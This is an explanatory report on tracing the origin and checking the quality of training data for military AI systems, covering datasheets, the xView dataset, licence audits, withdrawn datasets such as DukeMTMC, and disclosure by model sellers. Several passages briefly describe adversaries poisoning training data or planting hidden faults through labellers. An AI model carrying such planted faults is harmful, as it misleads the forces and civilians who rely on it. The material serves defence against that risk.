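# Traceability of training data in military AI and the verification of its quality

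## Training data in military AI and the problem of unknown origin

Training data is the set of examples from which developers build a machine-learning system, such as photographs, radar returns, repair logs and text. Armed forces use or plan to use such systems for tasks ranging from ship maintenance to target recognition, and much of the training data comes from outside the force. Some comes from public collections on the internet, some comes from commercial sellers, and some has already been used to train commercial models whose makers do not disclose their training data. Whoever approves a system for military use must then judge data that nobody in the force collected. Traceability is the ability to follow data from a trained system back to the people and circumstances that produced it. How much traceability a force needs, and how far other checks can replace it, are open questions.

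### How a model learns, and how developers test it

Developers can train a program to sort vehicles in drone photographs into trucks, tanks and buses without writing rules for what a tank looks like. They gather thousands of photographs, and people label each one with the answer the program should give. The program, or model, is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and for every photograph it outputs a probability for each label. It might give "truck" 0.6, "tank" 0.3 and "bus" 0.1 for a picture labelled "tank". A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled answer, which here is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The training software shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty. When the probability of "tank" has risen to 0.5, the penalty is down to 0.69. After many repetitions over the whole collection, the model mostly agrees with the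 labels.

A model is trained to match the labels in its data, which may be wrong. The training procedure compares the model's output only with the label, so if a labeller mistook a tractor for a tank, training pushes the model towards that mistake as strongly as towards a correct answer.

To measure a model's accuracy, developers keep some labelled examples out of training as a held-out test set. With 10,000 photographs, they might train on 9,000 and test on the other 1,000. If the model gets 950 of those right, its accuracy is 95 percent, with a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. That estimate applies only to photographs from the same pool, which were taken by the same cameras in the same season and labelled by the same people. If those labellers habitually confused tractors with tanks, a model that repeats their mistake will score higher than one that identifies the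 vehicles correctly.

The origin of test data matters too. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper on a language model for military users, separates test questions by how they were made. Military experts write every "gold" question and answer from scratch, without AI. For the "silver" sets, they check material that AI helped to produce, and no military expert reviews the "bronze" sets. The silver and bronze sets both come from the pipeline the developers built to generate synthetic training data, and the developers concede that some bias may remain even in the silver sets. They keep all of the questions hidden for reasons of national security. Only US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them, so outside readers cannot check the scores.

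In operation, the model receives yet another kind of data, unlabelled photographs taken that day of whatever the drone flies over. In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research point out that developers train models on data from the past, and the world may have changed since. Data can also fit one region but not another. In their example, a vision program learns to classify people as combatants because they carry weapons, which may be accurate in one region and badly wrong in another where civilians carry arms by custom. Engineers call such a difference between training data and operational data distribution shift. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by trying the system under more conditions, but *A Framework for the Assurance of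 AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), on AI in defence, warns that this can require more data than anyone could feasibly collect.

### Provenance, lineage, traceability and quality

People use several words loosely for what one might know about a dataset, and it helps to fix them with the vehicle photographs.

Provenance is where the data came from, including who collected them, when, how, why and under what assumptions. For example, a survey company might have photographed a port in the summer of 2019 to count lorries for an insurer, and assumed that anything under a tarpaulin was a lorry. Lineage is what people did to the data afterwards. A university might have copied the photographs, removed the blurred ones, paid workers to relabel the rest and merged them with a second collection, before a broker sold the result. Traceability joins the two, so if a classifier trained on the data misclassifies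 a tarpaulin-covered rocket launcher as a lorry, a force can trace the error back through the broker and the university to the survey company's assumption.

A broker selling image data may have documented every step since buying the images (their lineage) without knowing who took them (their provenance).

Data quality is how accurate, complete, current and representative the data are for a stated use. The port photographs might work very well for counting lorries at another port but be nearly useless for telling tanks from lorries in snow. Quality therefore has to be judged again for each use, even though provenance stays the same, and a seller's certificate cannot settle it for every use.

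### Where military developers get their data

The force's own records are the obvious first choice. Drone footage, radar tracks and repair logs come from people the force can still question about what they did. But developers can seldom get enough of these records. Joint operations scatter data among services, allies and contractors, as Afina and Grand-Clément explain, and each party processes its share to its own standard. Some owners cannot or will not share proprietary data, and classification and encryption hinder sharing even when everyone is willing. Some forces are still struggling to digitise the records of past operations, and the ways militaries collect data may not suit machine learning. The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a simpler reason for the shortage in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023): AI depends on many opportunities for training, and war is rare and unpredictable.

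The shortage is uneven. There may be plenty of data on equipment maintenance and supply routes, but far less on target identification or the daily movements of civilians, where a mistake is most likely to kill someone. Afina and Grand-Clément describe the result of too few examples as an "underfitted" model, one too simple for its task. A developer can instead choose a more flexible model, but it tends to memorise the few examples and then make errors on new ones.

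Open datasets are collections that anyone may download for free. Many began as material for academic research, and they can be large. A military force that uses one gets the photographs, the labels and sometimes a decent description of how it was made. Researchers have closely audited some of the best-known open datasets.

Purchased datasets come from firms that sell imagery, location records or social media material. The buyer can at least ask the seller where the data came from, but the seller may regard its methods as a trade secret. It may also sell the same files to other customers.

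Foundation models are large models that a company has trained on broad data and that others then adapt. A military developer fine-tunes such a model by training it further on a small dataset of its own. A model adapted to recognise vehicles, for example, may need far fewer photographs than one trained from scratch. But the force usually receives only the model's numerical parameters, not the data the company trained it on.

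Contractors have at least as much reason as the armed forces to use outside data. Much of the technology behind military AI comes from the commercial sector, as *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes for the United States. Afina and Grand-Clément likewise observe that the builders of military models are mostly private firms, and ask whether those firms have enough access to relevant military data. Firms without enough access will use whatever other data they can get.

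The origin of training data is sometimes only partly known. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, reportedly supplied Ukraine's armed forces in 2022 with a system that it had trained on more than two billion images from the Russian social network VKontakte. A user who knows the platform may still not know when a given picture was taken or whether the name on the account was real. Developers can also generate artificial data with simulators or other models, but the output may fail to reproduce the real world, and the generator itself depends on someone's data or assumptions.

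### The claim that unknown origin prevents verification

Afina and Grand-Clément argue that using open-source or purchased commercial data creates "traceability and transparency issues, which stand in the way of verifying its quality", and opens military actors to vulnerabilities. They add that a force that cannot trace the sources, motives, methods and assumptions behind its training data will have difficulty showing that it complies with the law, above all with the rule of distinction, which requires it to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects.

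Afina and Grand-Clément's main example is a commercial image service, Google Vision Cloud. In 2020 the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch showed that the service labelled a hand-held thermometer a "gun" when the hand was dark-skinned, and an "electronic device" when the same picture showed a light-skinned hand. Afina and Grand-Clément infer that a target-recognition system built on such a service could mistake dark-skinned civilians for people taking part in the fighting, and that training data need to be traceable. The first inference seems fair. The second needs more argument than they give it, because AlgorithmWatch exposed the fault by comparing two pictures, without tracing any training data. The comparison could not, however, identify the cause or the other objects that the service mislabels in the same way.

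For the sentence on open and purchased data, they cite only *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in *International Security* by Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and the same Jon Lindsay. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning lowers the price of prediction, which they define as filling in missing information from the information one has. When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as butter does when bread gets cheaper. Cheaper prediction therefore makes good data more valuable, along with judgment, which is deciding what is worth predicting and what to do about it.

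Commercial firms can often secure both the data and the agreement about aims that AI needs, but war usually offers neither. A Georgia Tech news release on the article gives the commercial example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks run on abundant, predictable traffic data and need people mainly when a road closes or an obstacle appears. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that forces that adopt AI will grow more complex, because they need people to look after data and judgment. Adversaries will also have more reason to attack the quality of a force's data, because whatever makes a force strong attracts attack, according to *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a first-person account of the study in The National Interest.

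*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) describes three ways data can fail. Biased data skew predictions, a lack of data on the situation at hand makes the machine unreliable, and data manipulated by an adversary make predictions "useless or worse". Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgment is easy to specify in advance. Logistics meets both conditions and suits automation, while strategy meets neither and suits people. A vehicle classifier that picks targets falls into their "automation risk" category, where the instruction is clear but the data are sparse, and the typical result is a targeting error. They also expect a clever enemy to "go beyond the training set", with tactics that none of the examples contained.

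This supports the vulnerability part of the CIGI claim fairly well, because if enemies have a growing reason to corrupt data, then data that have passed through unknown hands are a worry. The part about verification has less support. Neither the abstract of the 2022 article nor the 2020 essay discusses open or purchased training sets, and the reasoning from missing origin to unverifiable quality is Afina and Grand-Clément's own. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument also complicates that reasoning, because if the conditions of commerce do not hold in war, commercial data with a flawless history could still be the wrong data.

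### Twelve questions about origin

Afina and Grand-Clément offer an ungrouped list of twelve questions to help establish traceability. The questions are grouped below by the kind of knowledge they ask for.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Where do the data come from? Who collected them? Why? By what methods and within what parameters? |
| Lineage | Has anyone processed the data, and if so how, why and by whom? What cleaning and upkeep have they had, and from whom? How has the holder stored them? |
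| Sale | Has anyone sold the data, to whom and on what terms? Will anyone sell them on to other users? |
| Law | Which jurisdictions and laws apply? Who holds ownership or intellectual property rights? |
| Earlier use | Has anyone used the data to train AI models, and if so how and why? |

The question about resale concerns security as well as law, because an adversary who buys the same vehicle photographs can study what the classifier has probably learned and what its training data lacked. The question about earlier use matters for testing. If the maker of a foundation model has already trained it on the photographs that a force set aside for its test, the test set is no longer held out and the score will overstate the model's performance.

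None of the twelve questions covers the quality of the data. A supplier could answer all of them fully and truthfully even if a tenth of the labels in the dataset were wrong. The list has no weights or pass mark, so an official cannot use it to judge whether eight answers out of twelve are enough, or which four a force can do without. Most of the answers also have to come from the supplier.

### What a missing origin hides

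The claim that unknown origin hinders verification is easier to test as three separate claims: without provenance, a force cannot know what the labels mean, which cases someone left out, or who could have altered the data.

One labeller might label vehicle photographs "military truck" by checking registration records, and another by looking for green paint. Both methods give most vehicles the same label, so a reviewer looking through the collection may never notice which was used. But they give different labels to a farmer's old green lorry, and a classifier trained on the paint-based labels will identify it as military.

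Omissions are hard to detect by examining a dataset alone. A university that discarded blurred photographs, for example, may also have discarded those of vehicles half hidden under trees, which an army most wants to find. Statisticians call it selection bias when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those met in use. A force with even a modest set of its own photographs from the place of use could discover some of the gaps without learning who made the dataset.

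Each time a dataset is copied, merged or resold, more people have the opportunity to alter it, including people who might do so deliberately to plant a fault, which is known as data poisoning. The force can use a full history to identify these people, but not to determine whether any of them changed the data. Even if the original collector was reputable, the broker who eventually sold the data may not be.

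Training data of unknown origin may be unverified without being bad. An anonymous collection may have nearly perfect labels, while a force's own carefully documented archive may suit current use poorly because it comes from a desert war fifteen years ago. Bad data need repair or replacement, while unverified data need further checks, or a use in which an error would do little harm.

The risk of using an unverified dataset depends on whether an adversary may have tampered with it. If the only danger is carelessness, a dataset without a history is probably about as good as others of its kind, and a few well-chosen checks may be enough to confirm this. But an adversary who wanted to plant malicious data would prefer a dataset that nobody can trace.

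## Tracing an open dataset back to how it was collected

Open datasets are the easiest outside data to trace, because the files, the papers about them and many of the later copies are public. A verifier, meaning the person who must judge the data for the force, can do most of the work without anyone's cooperation. It goes in this order:

1. Find the original release and the paper that announced it. Developers often download a repackaged copy, so the verifier follows names, links and citations backwards until no earlier version turns up.
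2. Identify who collected the data and who paid. Author affiliations and acknowledgements often give both.
3. Recover the purpose and the selection rules: where the collectors looked, what they kept or discarded, and what they told the labellers to do.
4. List every later copy and what its maker changed, down to the files the developer actually used for training.
5. Mark what nobody can recover. If no source dates the photographs, the record should have a blank for the date, and not the year of the paper.

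### Datasheets

A datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer a standard set of questions, makes it much quicker to find out who collected the data, for what purpose and by what selection rules. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish test results and recommended uses for even the simplest component. Their datasheet has about fifty questions under seven headings, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

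| Heading | What the makers explain | What a verifier can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom and with whose money | Compare the original purpose with the military one, and look into the funder |
| Composition | What each example is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and any known errors | Count the files and classes, and compare the sample with the larger set |
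| Collection process | Instruments, dates, sampling method, and who did the work for what pay | Compare sensor, season and place with those of the intended use |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed or altered, and whether they kept the raw data | Repeat the processing on the raw data and see whether the result matches |
| Uses | Earlier uses, and tasks to avoid | Search earlier papers for reported faults, and rule out uses the makers warn against |
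| Distribution | Licence, restrictions from third parties, export controls | Compare the licence with the terms of the original sources |
| Maintenance | Contact person, corrections, updates, old versions | Find out whether the force's copy predates a correction |

Dataset makers can write down only the assumptions they noticed making. The survey company that photographed the port, for example, might not think to mention its assumption about tarpaulins.

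A datasheet is the dataset makers' own account, which the verifier still has to check. Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions, or offer them as proof of what a dataset contains. Parts of a datasheet may also be incomplete for legal reasons, since they concede that a candid one can expose its publisher to legal risk. Product teams who tried an early draft tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped under one heading, so Gebru and colleagues spread them among the others.

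The idea has lasted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations only admit training datasets to their registries if they have a datasheet, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few questions on security.

### The procedure applied to xView

xView is a public collection of labelled satellite images that defence organisations helped to make and that researchers still use. The original paper is easy to find. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, describe about a million objects in 60 classes, each with a box drawn around it, over more than 1,400 square kilometres of ground. They published in February 2018, a month before Gebru and colleagues circulated their first draft, so a verifier has to pick the answers out of the paper.

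The paper's affiliations show who collected the data. Its authors worked at or for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that seeks out commercial technology; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American government; and DigitalGlobe, the commercial supplier of the images.

The dataset's stated purpose was to serve as a general benchmark for research on detecting objects, including small ones, rare ones and ones that differ in detail, such as a sailboat and an oil tanker. Its creators suggest census mapping, economic reporting and disaster response as applications. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), which later used the dataset, gives its purpose as national security and disaster response. Neither account mentions targeting, and none of the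 60 classes is a military vehicle. A rocket launcher would presumably have been labelled as a type of truck, if it was labelled at all.

Lam and colleagues document their selection rules unusually well. They took the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and similar sites from open databases and checked whether satellite images covered them. Someone then searched the images by eye and outlined areas containing objects in the wanted classes. The team cut these areas into one-kilometre squares. Where several images covered a site, the team sometimes chose one to vary the weather in the dataset or to include a temporary construction site.

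The sites in xView were chosen because a person looking at a satellite picture could see something there. A site where every vehicle stood under trees or netting would probably have been left out, so a force should not expect xView to prepare a model for concealed vehicles. A verifier who had only the images would find it hard to notice this gap.

Under the labelling rules, each labeller handled one general category, such as trucks. Labellers gave the specific class, such as "cargo truck", when they could identify it, and otherwise used "truck". They skipped objects that were less than about 20 percent visible. The rules told them to box each building separately, but they sometimes drew one box around a cluster of buildings.

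To check the work, experts labelled six squares from each batch themselves and compared the results. A worker's box matched an expert's if their overlap was at least half of the total area the two covered. A batch passed if the workers had found at least 95 percent of the experts' objects (a recall of 0.95) and at least 75 percent of the workers' boxes matched an expert's (a precision of 0.75). If the experts drew 10,000 boxes, the workers could pass with about 12,700 boxes, of which 9,500 matched the experts' and about 3,200 matched none of them.

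There seem to have been four batches, which would make 24 expert squares, or under 2 percent of the area. Lam and colleagues sent failed batches back for repair. They report the pass marks but not the final batches' scores, and they do not state whether a match also required the same class.

Researchers modified the data before using it, though not drastically. Lam and colleagues cut the squares into tiles of 300 by 300 pixels for their experiments and cropped any box that crossed a tile's edge. The 2022 paper used tiles of 512 by 512. Descriptions of the dataset also changed. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) dates the release to 2017 and counts fewer than 200 scenes, whereas 1,400 square kilometres in one-kilometre squares comes to about 1,400 images. "Scenes" may mean the larger satellite images from which the team cut the squares,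 but a verifier who had only the later description could not tell.

Lam and colleagues answer most of the datasheet's questions on motivation, composition, collection and labelling. However, they map the sites without listing the countries, and they do not date the images, name the open databases or report how many candidate sites they rejected. They say almost nothing about distribution and maintenance, and give no licence, no contact for corrections and no plan for updates. A force could ask the agencies that made xView for the missing details, and the verifier should mark them as unknown until the agencies answer. The missing dates are probably the most serious gap, because without them nobody can tell how far a port or an airfield has changed since the images were taken.

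### What large audits of open datasets found

Few makers of open datasets describe their methods as thoroughly as Lam and colleagues. The largest audits come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning language models. For each dataset, they gathered every licence statement they could find in papers and on three websites that list or host datasets. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data rather than the accompanying code, sorted the results by permitted use, and compared them with the websites' listings.

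| Website | No licence listed | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The auditors traced each dataset to its authors, which cut the share without a known licence to about 30 percent. Many datasets therefore had licence information that was missing from the websites.

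Most of the errors behind these rates are omissions, because a missing licence counts as a mismatch and a restricted dataset with no listed licence counts as too permissive. But the listed licences are not very reliable either. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors agreed on 176, found no licence for 164 and found restrictions on 122. Some of the restrictions are debatable, because the auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. They attributed many of the overly permissive labels to contributors mistaking a licence on code for a licence on data.

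Volunteers also searched about 500 papers by hand to find the original sources of the text. For about 7 percent of the datasets, one source was an undisclosed scrape of web pages. Mahari and colleagues observe that developers write fewer datasheets than before, and attribute this to the scale of modern data collection and growing scrutiny of copyright.

In a later, broader audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the initiative compared the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of their sources. By volume, 21 percent of the text carried a non-commercial licence, but 99.8 percent had a source with such a restriction. For video, the figures were 33 and 99 percent. Longpre and colleagues left still images and geospatial data for future work, so neither audit covers data like xView. They also note that developers repackage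 text more often than speech or video, so the text figures may overstate the problem for images.

Both audits relied on human annotators. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) at the Korean company LG AI Research instead built a program to trace datasets. It finds a dataset's sources, then the sources of those sources, until it finds no more. They started from 3,612 datasets, mostly the most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face, and the longest chain had 16 links. The program traced 2,852 datasets whose licences seemed to allow commercial use, but only 605 of them (21 percent) still looked safe once it had taken their sources into account.

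That 21 percent probably underestimates what a court would allow. On each legal criterion, the program gives a dataset the worst score of any of its sources, so one restricted source is enough to fail it.

Kim and colleagues also tested the program on 216 datasets against answers that five legal experts had agreed on. The program's lists of direct and indirect sources depend on the quality of its searches, and in this test they overlapped with the agreed lists by 81 percent. Lawyers working separately reached 64 percent. They took about 40 minutes and cost $207 per dataset, compared with less than a minute and 29 cents for the program. LG was testing its own product, but the lawyers' score still suggests that a careful person with web access can miss many of a dataset's sources.

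Records also get lost between datasets and the models trained on them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, began with about 152,000 Hugging Face models and could link only about 40,000 of them to an identifiable dataset. They then checked 1,015 datasets with common permissive licences, which require every copy to include the licence text and a copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5 percent of the datasets. Among models trained on datasets that had both, only about 28 percent preserved the notice. The notice names the people who made the data, so a verifier loses a useful clue when it is missing.

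None of these audits measured the quality of the data or checked whether the labels were right. Licence errors are evidence that records get lost or misstated when datasets change hands, but not direct evidence that the data are poor. A licence is short, standard and legally important, so it seems reasonable to infer that people who lose it have probably lost other records too, such as the labelling instructions, but the audits did not test this. Mahari and colleagues claim that poor understanding of training data generally leads to worse models than developers expect, which is plausible, but their audit did not measure it.

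### How copying erases purpose and assumptions

Repackaging loses information because the images are in one set of files, while the purpose and the rules are in a paper or on a web page. Someone training a model can copy the images without the documentation. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes provenance information as scattered across papers, repositories and blogs, and rarely in a standard form. Even explicit warnings disappear from derived datasets, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

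Merging datasets causes problems that are harder to notice. In xView, the label "truck" means a truck that the labeller could not identify more specifically, while another dataset might use it for every truck, including pickups. If a developer merges the two, the label has both meanings, and nobody can separate them unless someone recorded which dataset each image came from. Merging also mixes the rules for selecting images. If one dataset contains only places where someone saw vehicles and the other is a random sample of countryside, the proportion of trucks in the merged data does not match that of any real place.

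Images scraped from the web may have no single original purpose to trace. Thousands of people took the pictures for their own reasons, perhaps to sell a car or remember a holiday, and a program then kept whatever passed its filter. The program's author can document the filter but not the photographers' reasons. Scraping is now a common way to build a dataset. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, YouTube alone supplied 71 percent of the video and 69 percent of the speech.

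Software can speed up tracing, but it cannot recover information that nobody recorded. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that read a dataset's description on Hugging Face, follow it to papers, code and blogs, extract the names of the source datasets, and repeat the process for each source. The system therefore depends on what earlier makers chose to document. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that logs the provenance of each record, but users cannot add that provenance to existing datasets.

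### Civilian and withdrawn datasets in military-linked research

On one day in March 2014, researchers used surveillance cameras to record thousands of students walking across the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. They wanted to improve software that follows people from one camera to the next, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Facial Recognition Software Developed at Duke Linked to Chinese Surveillance Programs* (2019). They put the footage on a public website under the name DukeMTMC, and academics, security contractors and military researchers downloaded it.

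Other researchers soon made new datasets from it. *DukeMTMC4ReID* (2017) presents one for re-identification, recognising the same person across different cameras. The paper acknowledges grants from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Department of Homeland Security.

In 2018 alone, more than 90 research projects in China publicly acknowledged using the Duke footage, according to *Duke MTMC*, an online investigation of the dataset. The users included the National University of Defense Technology and the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army. *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), a report in the student newspaper The Duke Chronicle that draws on a research project called Megapixels, names the same two universities.

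These cases show military-linked research, but an Air Force grant or a paper from a military academy does not establish that any system in service was trained on the footage. If one was, the footage's original purpose would matter a good deal. The cameras filmed mostly students on one campus on one day in March, so a model trained only on that footage would have training data with little variation in clothing, age or weather.

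The makers of DukeMTMC later withdrew it, but copies survived. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC or either of two face datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports its findings that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M stayed widely available after withdrawal, through file-sharing sites and derived datasets, and that researchers used the withdrawn data hundreds of times in papers published months later. Derived datasets are common, and in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Arvind Narayanan counts at least 20 that build on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

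Some evidence suggests that use of a withdrawn dataset eventually declines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that an earlier search found 21 GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, while a new search in December 2022 found four. But the new search relied on the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed a derived dataset with a different name.

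Someone looking for the Duke footage today might find *DukeMTMC-Re-ID* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue entry that lists the institution as "No Organization". Its one-sentence abstract explains the two steps of person re-identification but does not mention a campus, a camera or a withdrawal. A verifier who relied only on this entry would record the wrong year and no collector.

Withdrawing a dataset makes tracing harder because it removes the official copy, the obvious reference for checking whether someone has altered the files still in circulation. Unless the makers published a digital fingerprint of the original, the verifier can only compare one unofficial copy with another.

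### The case for data that anyone can inspect

Defenders of open data can fairly reply that anyone can at least inspect it. *Large image datasets* (2020) sharply criticises ImageNet, a huge public collection of labelled photographs, but credits it with allowing scrutiny that datasets kept secret do not. *Multimodal datasets* calls closing datasets after a critical audit "often a step backwards", because closing them does little about the underlying faults.

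The record supports advocates of open datasets to a fair extent. Mahari and colleagues could correct many licences only because the datasets and the papers were public. Inspection also reveals faults in the data itself. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that reviewers judged 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 people categories potentially offensive, and that an outside audit led the makers of another collection, Tiny Images, to withdraw it.

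However, making a dataset open to inspection does not ensure that anyone inspects it in time. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* notes that LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, was found in December 2023 to contain links to child abuse imagery. Even a thorough inspection of xView would not reveal which sites its makers rejected.

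A force can still check far more of an open dataset with a broken history than of a commercial model whose maker will not disclose its training data. For example, its own analysts could relabel a few dozen xView squares and count how often their labels differ from the originals.

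## Getting information on origin from sellers of data and models

A verifier can trace an open dataset by reading the papers about it and comparing the copies. When an armed force buys data or models, the seller holds most of the information about their origin, and the verifier has to ask for it. The buyer can at least refuse to pay without it, but whether that works depends on whether the seller ever had the records, may lawfully share them, and needs the sale.

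### How a purchased dataset loses its history

Suppose an army wants its vehicle classifier to work on snowy roads. The project office orders 200,000 labelled photographs of vehicles in winter from a defence contractor, which buys them from a data broker (a firm that collects data from many sources and resells it). The broker has dashboard-camera footage from an insurer, drone pictures from a mapping company and a batch of images from another broker. The first broker pays a labelling company to mark the vehicles, and that company passes half the work to a subcontractor abroad. Some months later the army receives the image files, a table of labels and a licence.

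The order specifies a number, a subject and a season but no records of origin, so a bidder who includes the cost of keeping such records looks more expensive than one who doesn't. Once the broker has put its three collections into one folder under new file names, it may no longer be able to tell which pictures came from the insurer. It may never have known where the other broker got its images. Losses also compound from firm to firm. If records pass through four firms and each loses a random 10 percent of them, about 66 percent reach the army (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

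The labelling company knows what its workers counted as a military truck, because it wrote their instructions and answered their questions. The army gets the labels without the instructions, and may not know that a subcontractor was involved. This makes the labels harder to interpret and also creates a security risk. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker point out in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debates about human control of military AI concentrate on the operator and overlook the people who create and curate the data, whom an adversary could use to introduce hidden faults.

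Even an honest broker has a reason to refuse questions about where its data came from, because its sources are a trade secret. The list of sources may be the most valuable thing it owns, since an army that learned the data came from an insurer, for example, could buy from that insurer directly next time. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the data, although a dishonest broker would give the same excuse.

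Licence terms can also prevent a seller from disclosing where data came from. If the insurer sold its footage on condition that nobody name the insurer as the source, the broker cannot lawfully tell the army who supplied it. The army's own licence may limit who can see the files, so the project office needs to make sure it covers outside testers, allied forces and whichever contractor maintains the system later.

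### Models trained before the military buyer appeared

The buyer of a foundation model may never see any of its training data, whereas the buyer of a dataset can look at the photographs in it. Some model buyers get only a connection to a model that runs on the developer's computers.

The developer has usually finished training the model before the military buyer appears, so the buyer had no chance to ask for particular records to be kept. A buyer with enough money could commission and document new data, such as winter photographs, but it cannot pay the developer for information about the original training data that was never recorded.

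Developers also train foundation models on datasets they bought from others. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) list the ways developers acquire data: public datasets, web crawling, records of how customers use their products, licensed collections, new material from paid workers, and synthetic data. They note that the public knows little about the licensing contracts. A developer that buys images from a broker is in the same position as the army with its winter photographs, and a force that buys the finished model is one step further from the source. If the developer trained its model on another model's output, the other model's training data matters too.

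Defence contractors often buy a foundation model and fine-tune it for the force. A contractor can document the few thousand photographs it used for fine-tuning very well, and its paperwork may look complete even though it covers a tiny part of the model's training data. A verifier should ask for one record for the fine-tuning data and another for the foundation model.

A bad source is much harder to remove from a model than from a dataset. If the second broker's images turn out to be forgeries, the army can delete them and retrain its classifier. Deleting files does not change a foundation model already trained on them. Researchers have tried "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to reduce the influence of chosen examples. But Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attackers used the adjustment to reconstruct the data it was supposed to remove. Retraining without the bad source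 would work, but few customers could persuade a developer to do that.

### What model developers disclose

Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they make public. The average was about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

Changes in scoring may explain part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and set a higher bar for several of them. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies no longer publish information they once disclosed. Companies have also become less willing to take part. Thirty percent of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

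Twenty of the indicators concern training data and are specific enough for a buyer to use. They cover the five largest sources of each kind of data, the instructions that paid workers received, where those workers were, how the developer filtered the data, and whether any outsider has direct access to it. Another indicator covers whether the developer measured the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. No company disclosed this adequately, so an armed force has little reason to trust a developer's published scores as a measure of performance on unfamiliar data.

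The differences between companies are more encouraging. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on the resources used to build a model, including data and computing power. Business customers may be getting better documentation because they insist on it, although four companies are too few to be sure. Releasing a model's parameters does not guarantee openness about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released theirs but averaged only 30 points overall.

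The scores reflect only what companies publish. A company with a low score might still have good records and show them to a defence customer under a confidentiality agreement.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this, intended as "a common minimal baseline". The duty began in August 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

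According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these summaries should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. A photographer wants to know whether a developer used her pictures, but a military force checking the data also wants to know who could have altered them and what the labels meant. Slaughter and May note that developers may give less detail about licensed data, so a summary may reveal least about material from commercial sellers.

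The public summaries of training content have so far been poor by one research group's standards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a framework for judging them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, reports that the group had found 39 summaries when enforcement began and thought another 20 models should have had one. Of the 38 it had graded, most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. These grades reflect the group's own reading of the law, and a regulator might be more lenient. The group's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that it has since found 80 summaries, and cites a press report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

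### What acquisition rules tell a buyer to ask for

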